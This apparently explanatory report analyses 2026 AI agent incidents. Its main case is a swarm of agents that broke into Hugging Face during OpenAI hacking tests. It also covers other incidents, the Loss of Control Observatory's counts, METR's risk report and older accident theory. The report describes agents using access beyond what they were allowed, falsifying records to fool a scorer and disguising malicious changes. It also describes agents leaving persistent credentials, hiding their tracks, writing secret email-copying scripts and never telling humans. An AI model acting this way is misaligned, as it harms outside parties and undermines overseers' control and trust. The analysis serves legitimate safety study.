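| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
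| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the target software | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. They note that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. For reasons the investigators couldn't work out, some agents thought that part of the scorer, or the software they were supposed to hack, might run on Hugging Face's machines. The successor asked other agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none.

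### How it faded and how OpenAI found out

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but nobody has established what it was.

Activity had therefore fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them misunderstood what had happened. One decided that a service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. So the attack provides little evidence of how well such a group would cope with people actively trying to stop it, as a lasting takeover would require.

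On 13 July other agents took over from the board's first coordinators and regained administrator access to OpenAI's software server. They also introduced digital signatures after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signatures.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, though only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. After the 19 July alarm on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

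OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but detecting a known attack in old records is easier than recognising a new one. The alarm on 27 June reached people who could have stopped the test but didn't think it necessary.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had developed in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or what happened on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators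 say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted.

On their second visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. By the third visit they had about 1,300, which they estimate cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators say these agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An attacker had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking title, and a third agent described this without making clear that it was malicious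 or deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

The investigators warn that summaries like these may make the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, so conclusions about the group's competence and detailed accounts of its teamwork deserve caution. The evidence for the break-in itself doesn't depend on the summaries, because Hugging Face detected it independently and the stolen credentials matched.

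### What a group does to individual errors

Agents on the message board often repaired each other's mistakes, whereas the formula for long plans assumes that one agent carries out the plan and nobody else repairs its mistakes.

The agents corrected some mistaken theories. Their machines occasionally crashed and went back to an earlier state, and the agents hoped to use these resets to load easier target software. One agent blamed the resets on a lack of memory, but the group dropped the idea after others reported resets with plenty of memory free. Another agent decided from very little evidence that the resets came at regular intervals, and it predicted the next one. The prediction failed, and others quickly said so. Eventually an agent built an automatic log so that the group could test its theories on better data.

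The group could also learn from a mistake that ended an agent's run. When one agent tried to force a reset and never returned, others warned everyone not to try the same thing. A lone agent could not have used that lesson, because its run would already have ended.

Some agents acted as backups for others. One team had prepared a replacement for its target software and made a single agent responsible for it. The replacement disappeared while that agent wasn't responding. A teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When the responsible agent came back, it thanked the teammate and left the arrangement in place.

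The board also let a project outlast the agents working on it. The founder's research continued after the founder gave its notes to a successor with more budget. An agent's time horizon doesn't measure how long a project can last when agents hand it on like this.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer worked. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would send information to the board after the run ended. The program could break the scoring and make the agent fail, without benefiting it in any way. The agent that suggested this decided the risk was too high and deleted its program minutes before submitting. Its successor revived the project and had other agents recruit volunteers that were nearly out of budget. After many failures, one volunteer, with technical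 help from about half a dozen others, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Simple probability explains why a group like this can achieve so much more than its members could alone. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent has a 5% chance of completing each one. An agent that tries each step once would complete the project about once in ten trillion attempts. If 100 agents try each step and share any success, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the chance of completing all ten steps is about 94%.

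The calculation assumes that agents can recognise success, that a failure affects only the agent that failed, and that agents fail independently. Success was easy to recognise in the attack, since a command either ran on Hugging Face's servers or didn't. It would be much harder to tell whether a plan to win over a government was working. A bad experiment in the attack usually ended only one agent's run, but in a takeover attempt one careless agent might alert the people who could shut down all the others.

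The agents' errors were only partly independent. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model and relied on the same paper, so they shared the false belief about the scorer, which they didn't correct in 70,000 messages. They also had almost no way to discover the mistake, because their runs ended before they could see a score. The successor wanted a volunteer to report whether it had passed. The investigators found no volunteer that did, although they couldn't trace how the last attempt they found had ended. Having more agents couldn't correct a mistake they shared, just as averaging a model's answers couldn't in the work by Hägele and colleagues.

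The mistake also did more harm because the agents shared it. An agent working alone that believed in the imaginary check might have wasted its own budget, but on the board the belief led hundreds of agents towards falsifying records and breaking into another company.

Coordination also caused problems. The successor complained that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. Agents could ask others to hold off or veto a plan, but some ignored these requests. One proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when it received none. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to leave them alone, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious.

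Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. This is nearly certain for the messages sent after a run had ended, because a lone agent can't learn anything after it has stopped. The claim is a judgement for the other achievements, and the investigators acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. Individual agents made several of the most important discoveries. The one that found the Hugging Face credentials also found the first weakness, and with tens of thousands of agents running, a few would probably have done exceptionally well without a message board. A better test would give isolated agents the same total budget and compare their results with the group's.

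Even so, it is no longer safe to conclude that a group will fail at a long plan just because each member would fail alone. The group's chances depend more on how much its members' errors differ, how soon it detects them and how much damage a single failure does.

Large groups also raise the risk of accidents. One agent obtained a key that could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to do so because of the ethical risk. If each of the 700 attackers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something destructive, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 50%. The other agents could have warned everyone not to do it again, but they couldn't have restored a company's deleted data.

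### Whose accident was it?

Some of the disagreement about how to classify the attack comes from confusing OpenAI's position with that of its agents. Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in the title of *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, published the day after OpenAI's admission. That description is fair for OpenAI, which didn't intend the attack and attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

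ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, objects to headlines that said a model had "gone rogue", and cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who called the coverage abysmal. There is some evidence that the test conditions made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software of its commercial products. This is a useful result, but OpenAI designed the experiments after the attack and has an interest in the answer.

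The agents knew they were crossing a boundary, so the break-in was not an accident on their part. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its exercise. Moral doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board first. A third agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

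The episode did include accidents. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused a crash that was of no use to them and helped to reveal what they were doing. Agents also destroyed their own runs in failed experiments, which lost them time. By contrast, the agents worked towards the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The case for reckless pursuit

Most of the evidence fits reckless pursuit of a task better than deliberate takeover. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Astral Codex Ten calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking.

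The agents wanted a high score, but these accounts differ about what they hoped to find. Willison and OpenAI say that they were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues report that about 60% of the sampled agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of other attempts, but add that these motives were hard to separate.

The difference still matters for judging how far the behaviour might go. An agent has no further use for Hugging Face once it has stolen the answer to its own exercise. A method of fooling the scorer would help every agent on every exercise, so a group looking for such a method has more reason to keep going and to collect whatever access it can.

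The agents' attempts at concealment are also consistent with trying to get a high score. In every case the investigators saw in which the agents discussed falsifying records, their stated reason was to deceive the automated scorer. They planned this openly in their written reasoning, which a human could have read. They did give some malicious changes at Hugging Face harmless-looking descriptions, apparently to avoid suspicion, but they rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. The investigators can't rule out stronger examples, partly because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to look for them.

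### Signs of an early takeover

Christiano and Cotra both compared the attack to a takeover, and the most worrying evidence for that comparison is how the agents treated one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, accepted orders from agents with no authority over them and sometimes asked the board for permission when they should have asked a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. One said that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, while others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one.

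The sacrifices were less selfless than they can look, because many volunteers were nearly out of budget or believed they were poisoned, and so had little to lose. But one agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, after others pressed it to. Another wanted to keep its remaining budget but decided that fairness and the value to the group mattered more.

OpenAI thinks this loyalty developed from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. When they came across other agents outside that tool, they behaved as if they were still meant to cooperate. This explanation is plausible and doesn't require the agents to have had any plan against people. It is only partly reassuring, because agents that readily help one another would also be useful to a group with a worse aim.

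There is no good evidence that the agents were seeking lasting control. The successor seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it found no link to the exercises, and the investigators found no plan to keep the access for its own sake. But they didn't test what the agents would have done in other circumstances, and many runs ended too abruptly to show what the agents would have done next.

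Some of the access lasted anyway. In June, agents created permanent administrator accounts on OpenAI's software server. In July, others left keys and tools there that remained usable after their own runs ended. Through the board, later agents could start from the access earlier ones had gained. The group could therefore keep its power even if each agent wanted only a good score and had no interest in the access once its own task was over.

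On 19 July, for example, agents running on a different research model used these keys to get into OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents captured the flag in one of the exercises at 17:34 UTC by solving it in the intended way. Three minutes later, OpenAI began shutting down the runs.

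## Other incidents and what they add up to

Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, agents have caused trouble in an inbox, at a gym and in other organisations' tests, usually on a much smaller scale. The table applies the three questions about aim, knowledge and lasting control to eight of these cases.

| Incident | Harm served the aim? | Knew of the boundary? | Sought lasting control? | Best fit |
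|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agent deletes a researcher's email | No | At first, but it may have lost track | No | Accident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a real firm during a test | No | Apparently not | No sign | Accident |
| Mythos 5 uses fake accounts in a government test | Yes | Yes | No sign | Reckless pursuit of a task |
| OpenClaw agent takes a gym customer's place | Yes | Unclear | No sign | Reckless pursuit, or nobody had set a boundary |
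| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | No sign | Undecided |
| Alibaba's ROME agent tries to mine cryptocurrency | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Power-adjacent subgoal, motive unknown |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly | No harm occurred | Partly | No sign | None of the three |
| Grok Bot keeps requesting access after a refusal | No harm occurred | Yes | No sign | None of the three |

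Several of these entries are guesses, because the public rarely sees an agent's full reasoning.

### Agents that lost the thread

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. According to AI Digests' *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026), the same setup had worked for days on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut it down there. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages.

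AI Digests traces the failure to context compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's record gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this. If the summary left out her instruction to wait, the agent no longer had any record of it, and the deletions were an accident. The agent had succeeded on the test inbox for days, but this fault appears only when there is too much to read.

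Yue's orders to stop make the case harder to classify. Il Foglio says the agent ignored them. The later deletions were reckless if the agent read her orders and carried on, but still accidental if the software didn't pass new messages to a busy agent. Yue knew which machine to go to in order to stop the agent, but Il Foglio cites a report by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations didn't know how to stop a misbehaving agent quickly.

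Compaction also came just before a much stranger case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. According to *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026), an internal research model in a training run on 17 October had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. The summary it received after compaction was accurate, but it went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed a colleague had rebuilt the environment. It then wrote code that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address, and in its reasoning it called the recipient "attacker".

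The agent reread its original assignment and saw that it had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It reported that the email feature was ready, and it never delivered the fitness document. The scripts never ran. OpenAI's automated monitoring found the case, and OpenAI found eight similar ones in the same training run.

The agent seems to have carried out part of a plot without having any reason for one. The scripts alone would suggest espionage, but the agent had no apparent use for the copied email. Copying it did nothing for the fitness document either, so the agent wasn't recklessly pursuing its assigned task. Nor was the copying an accident, because the agent meant it to be secret.

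OpenAI suspects the behaviour is connected to training data meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads. It has removed one such dataset, but similar behaviour appeared in models that had never trained on it. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic has described its Opus 5.5 model spontaneously writing prompt injections. OpenAI doesn't consider a common cause established. If confusion can produce behaviour like this, a search for a hidden motive may find nothing, so comparing an agent's actions with its assignment is probably the better check.

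Behavior that results from product design can also look like defiance. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 unapproved attempts in five days to reach accounts belonging to staff at NewCore, a security company. One employee turned down a bot's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon. The bot promised to stop, tried again the next morning, and later denied having made any requests.

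xAI's explanation was that a built-in feature starts these checks in the background without waiting for the user. The bot had therefore probably made a promise that had no effect on the feature. Its denial may have been an honest mistake too, since Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* says it had no record of what it had tried. From the employee's side, it was still an agent that agreed to stop and didn't.

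### Tests that reached real targets

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents, summarised by the Hindustan Times, in which models being tested on hacking exercises had a live internet connection by mistake. Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

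If Opus 4.7 mistook the real business for the fictional one, the harm was an accident. The model meant to break in, but harming a real firm did not help it complete the exercise. The people who set up the test made the first mistake by leaving it connected to real systems.

The early Opus 4.6 and the research model both apparently recognised that something was wrong. The research model stopped, which limited the damage, while Opus 4.6 seems to have tried to stop but botched the attempt. A failed attempt to stop is an unusual way for unreliability to cause harm, and it is worrying because most safety training addresses whether a model will try to stop, not whether it can. Mythos 5's package differs from both cases because, after the upload, the harm could spread without further action by the model.

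On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar breach, which Anadolu says happened during a test by the firm Irregular. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes Meta as saying that its agent "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had models attack outsiders during tests of hacking ability. Such similar mistakes at three companies suggest a weakness in how the industry runs these tests, as well as in particular models.

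### Boundaries crossed to finish a job

AISI deliberately gave agents live internet access in its cyber tests, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, according to Anadolu, Mythos 5 used fake accounts imitating real people to get access to a service for attempted attacks, then tried to hide its tracks. This is good evidence of reckless pursuit, because an agent that covers its tracks has presumably taken some account of the rule it broke.

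About 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action. The 19 actions occurred in ten runs, whereas random scattering would have spread them over about 18. An agent that had crossed one boundary was evidently more likely to cross another in the same run, or some exercises tempted agents far more than others. Either way, stopping each run at its first violation would have prevented up to nine of the 19 actions.

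IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents, including one from AISI's tests, at the second of the five levels on its scale for loss of control.

Agents can behave the same way on much smaller jobs. An Australian man used an OpenClaw agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. Anadolu says the agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the gym allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the agent did this without its user's knowledge. It later apologised but couldn't restore the other customer's position.

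Bruce Schneier, the security expert, told Anadolu that this was a perfect example of an AI doing what somebody wanted in a way they didn't want. He imagined an agent hacking an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight. One such agent would be a nuisance, but if most passengers had one, the airline's bookings could become useless, even though each agent was only trying to get its user a seat.

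Meta employees have since made similar complaints. Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by Muse, Meta's assistant, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. One employee only found out that Muse had read private messages in the app Signal because it reminded them to answer one. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed several of the actions on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

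The OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to classify. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it as the hacking of an Australian government website, which doesn't establish the agent's purpose. Reports of that breach and another at the US Department of Education prompted Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, to investigate. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the firm found OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including sites run by the FBI and the Mayo Clinic.

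Most of that data was public, and reading it did not necessarily cross any boundary. But the investigators also found attempts to create accounts, locate exposed configuration files and erase records. The attempts to erase records suggest that at least some of the agents knew they had crossed a boundary. They don't establish what happened in the Medicare portal, since different agents may have had different reasons for their actions.

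Of these incidents, the one involving ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closest to a deliberate attempt to acquire resources. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025, researchers working with ROME noticed unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and to open connections past a firewall. Mining turns computing power into money, which is the kind of behaviour Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. What ROME would have done with the money is unknown. It might have had a lasting plan and been mining to pay for its own computers, or it might have picked up the habit in training and had no further use for the coins.

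### What the counts can bear

The most often quoted figure for how frequently incidents happen comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that runs the government-backed Loss of Control Observatory. It counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Eastern Eye reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice June's total, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year.

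In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collect incidents for the centre by searching X (formerly Twitter) for posts that combine words about AI with words about scheming. They keep only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, screen them, and score each reported incident out of nine. A report that scores at least five counts as an incident, and several reports of the same event count once. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they found 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts.

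The observatory defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users want. But it also counts incidents with clear evidence of scheming-related behaviour, which can be a single, unconcealed action against the user's intentions. The "loss of control" in the observatory's name is therefore much broader than the UN panel's definition, since the 11.3 incidents a day could include cases where a developer easily stopped a rule-breaking agent. The observatory says that most of its cases caused no significant harm.

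The monthly count rose 4.9-fold from the first month of the study to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This is decent evidence that the increase wasn't just more talk. It isn't evidence that a given agent had become more likely to misbehave, because the number of incidents counted depends on four things:

incidents counted = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share posted

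If people gave agents three times as many tasks and became 50% more likely to post about a problem, the count would rise 4.5-fold even if the agents behaved no differently. Posts on X can't show how many tasks went well. Tasks are also getting longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one long-running model after seeing failures its earlier tests had missed, then added safeguards and restored limited access.

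The August record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Over 30 days, 11.3 incidents a day adds up to about 339 and 10.5 a day to about 315, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The near-doubling from June to July is too large to be chance, but for June to be so low, the count must have fallen after March. Steadily worsening agents alone wouldn't produce a fall followed by a rise. News of the Hugging Face attack also broke during the 30 days, and probably made people more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour.

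Other biases make the count too low. An incident is counted only if somebody notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it publicly. Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's posts came from software developers. The count also misses any misbehaviour that an agent hides well.

Every other tally is selective in its own way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, where METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from OpenAI. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reflects how much detail each company published, so it would be unfair to hold it against Anthropic.

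OpenAI has since published far more. The Indian Express reported in September that the company had disclosed six new cases while announcing a system for such disclosures, and by 21 November its series of reports had grown to over two dozen. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. The gap isn't surprising, since a company has reason to disclose few incidents and a plaintiff has reason to allege many.

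None of these tallies can show whether accidents or deliberate acts do more harm. The observatory looks for scheming, and METR catalogues only cases where an agent acted against its user's intentions. If an agent corrupted a database by accident, its user would have little reason to describe that as scheming, and METR wouldn't include it. Both collections leave out most accidents by design, so the small number of accidents in them isn't evidence that accidents are rare.

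The incidents also provide almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case among their 698 incidents, but by the usual 95% limit, the true share could still be as high as one in 230. At 11.3 incidents a day, that would mean about 18 catastrophes a year. That figure is absurd as an estimate, but several hundred minor incidents can't rule it out.

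Better incident records would help more than larger counts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and search their training data. Companies also know how many tasks their agents carry out, so their logs could provide that total, which is missing from the posts on X.

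### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR collected its 44 incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether the agents that AI companies used internally could have started a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

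Most of the evidence on motive comes from cases of cheating. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to use a particular AI model through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. The agent acknowledged that the instructions called for that model, but noted that the scorer checked only the results, so it used a free model it found online. A shortage of computing power is thus enough to make an agent look for more, even without any larger ambition. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

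In 25 of the 44 incidents, an agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. This agrees with the table, where only ROME leaves the question of lasting control open.

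According to the report, the agents lacked strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to model adversaries. They were strong on tasks where they could try something, see at once whether it had worked and try again. They were much weaker where feedback was slow or a failed attempt was risky, as would be the case for most of a takeover. When METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 16 good and 16 bad strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, the models did little better than guessing at telling them apart.

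Some of the failures were comic. 80,000 Hours reports that Opus 4.7 was given four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in any of its four runs. Another organisation put an agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, where the agent ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. An agent that makes mistakes like these would struggle to stay hidden inside a company for weeks.

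METR also tested how much protection the companies' monitoring gave. David Rein, one of its researchers, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious model, and he got past the monitors with modest effort. But he planned in private, whereas current models have to do much of their planning in writing. If the monitors had read his notes, they would have caught him almost immediately. He estimated that a model attempting anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most. This reassurance depends partly on being able to read what models write, so it would weaken if companies stopped reading it or models learned to plan without writing.

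People can supply the missing judgement, though. Il Foglio describes a 2025 campaign by a Chinese group in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work while humans chose the targets. METR's finding is not a reason to worry less about agents that work for people in this way.

The assessment was a pilot and involved compromises. Companies could have confidential details removed. They could also withdraw without the public knowing, so a company with something to hide could have left. METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

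METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. ITPro says METR will carry out two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring. The reports are still to come.

Until those reports appear, the summer's incidents are the best guide to whether the finding still holds. Agents had improved in at least one of the missing abilities. In the Hugging Face attack, some of them learned to falsify records in small tests, and Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done in the AISI case. But the July agents still wrote down their plans where a person could read them, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. "Plausibly small, not robust" may still be right,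 but it describes models that were already several generations of training behind by the autumn.

### Whether control has already gone

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that he sees these incidents as an alignment problem rather than rogue AI, because the systems pursued the objectives they were given but not in the way their operators intended. He said that the danger imagined in science fiction, an AI that rapidly grows more intelligent until nobody can control it, "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He also distrusts the companies' accounts, because alarming stories attract investors by making their systems look powerful, and could lead to regulation that puts the largest companies in charge of oversight.

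His suspicion of the companies is reasonable, but it explains only some of the cases. Hugging Face detected its own intruders. AISI, a government body, reported the fake accounts, and a gym customer lost a place on a waiting list. Schneier similarly says that talk of a marketing stunt became much less convincing once other testers saw the same behaviour. Outside investigators can have commercial motives too, since NewCore sells security for AI agents and Asymmetric Security sells forensic services. Still, it would be a big coincidence if everyone were exaggerating in the same direction.

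Stuart Russell, quoted by the Hindustan Times, gives the July agents as his main example of control already lost. He says they took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face. He says such events have so far stayed in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets. His broader worry is how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

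Russell is right about July under the UN panel's definition, because for some days nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining those agents. Thickstun is also right that no runaway intelligence was involved. They could agree on every fact in the table. They seem to differ over what comes next, and the incidents are weaker evidence about that. Russell's argument depends on systems becoming far more capable than people. Failures like July's are mainly a security problem unless that happens, in which case companies will be managing those systems with controls that have already failed against clumsy ones.

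Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, who doubted in 2025 that more capable models would necessarily escape human control, have moved closer to Russell's view. The Indian Express reports that they now concede that companies have implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have got better at exploiting weak environments. But they don't think humans are losing control of AI, because the agents were still working on tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that agents have persistent goals of their own.

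Words can blur these distinctions. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that calling systems "deceptive", "scheming" or "rogue" assumes intentions that their behaviour may not support. "Scheming" would be a natural word for the email scripts, for example, but probably the wrong one. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, has a different objection. She says that companies describe their systems as autonomous when a failure is spectacular and as misused tools when it is mundane, and both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company.

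The evidence would favour Russell's view more clearly if agents pursued goals of their own, resisted attempts to stop them, or repeatedly defeated serious efforts to contain them. Most of the known incidents can't show whether agents could defeat such efforts, because the controls were missing, misconfigured or ignored. NewCore did have a working control, which required a person to approve each request. It blocked Grok Bot all 31 times, but the bot wasn't trying to get round it.

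## Accidents in older complex systems

AI agents have a short record, and most of their known incidents were small. Older automated systems have been in use for much longer, and official investigators have studied some of their worst failures in detail.

Accidents can kill as many people as a war. In 1975, the Banqiao dam and others near it burst during a typhoon in China, killing tens of thousands of people. Some estimates exceed 200,000. Computer networks and trading systems are closer to the work of AI agents, and accidents in them have mostly cost money. One of the largest, a faulty software update in 2024, cost several billion dollars.

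### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. They also have tight coupling, meaning that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little spare time or material and few alternative methods. Complexity makes a failure hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

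Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Some pumps stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed. They misread the other instruments, decided that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The valve was itself a safety device, which illustrates Perrow's warning that adding such devices also adds ways for a system to fail.

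Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory implied. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety to constant training, duplicated checks, a habit of reporting one's own mistakes, and letting whoever knows most make decisions in an emergency. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

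This reply is partly compatible with Perrow's theory, because a pilot who can't land on the carrier can usually fly round and try again. That gives the carrier some of the slack that Perrow thought dangerous systems lacked. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He sided mostly with Perrow because he found so many close calls in an organisation that had strong reasons to be careful.

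Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected that Perrow's theory explains few real accidents and that nobody can measure complexity or coupling well enough to test it. Even Three Mile Island looks more like a failure to learn than an unavoidable accident. The same kind of valve had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned. Perrow also classed dams as fairly simple systems, yet the Banqiao dam failure killed far more people than any accident at a nuclear plant.

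### The Morris worm, 1988

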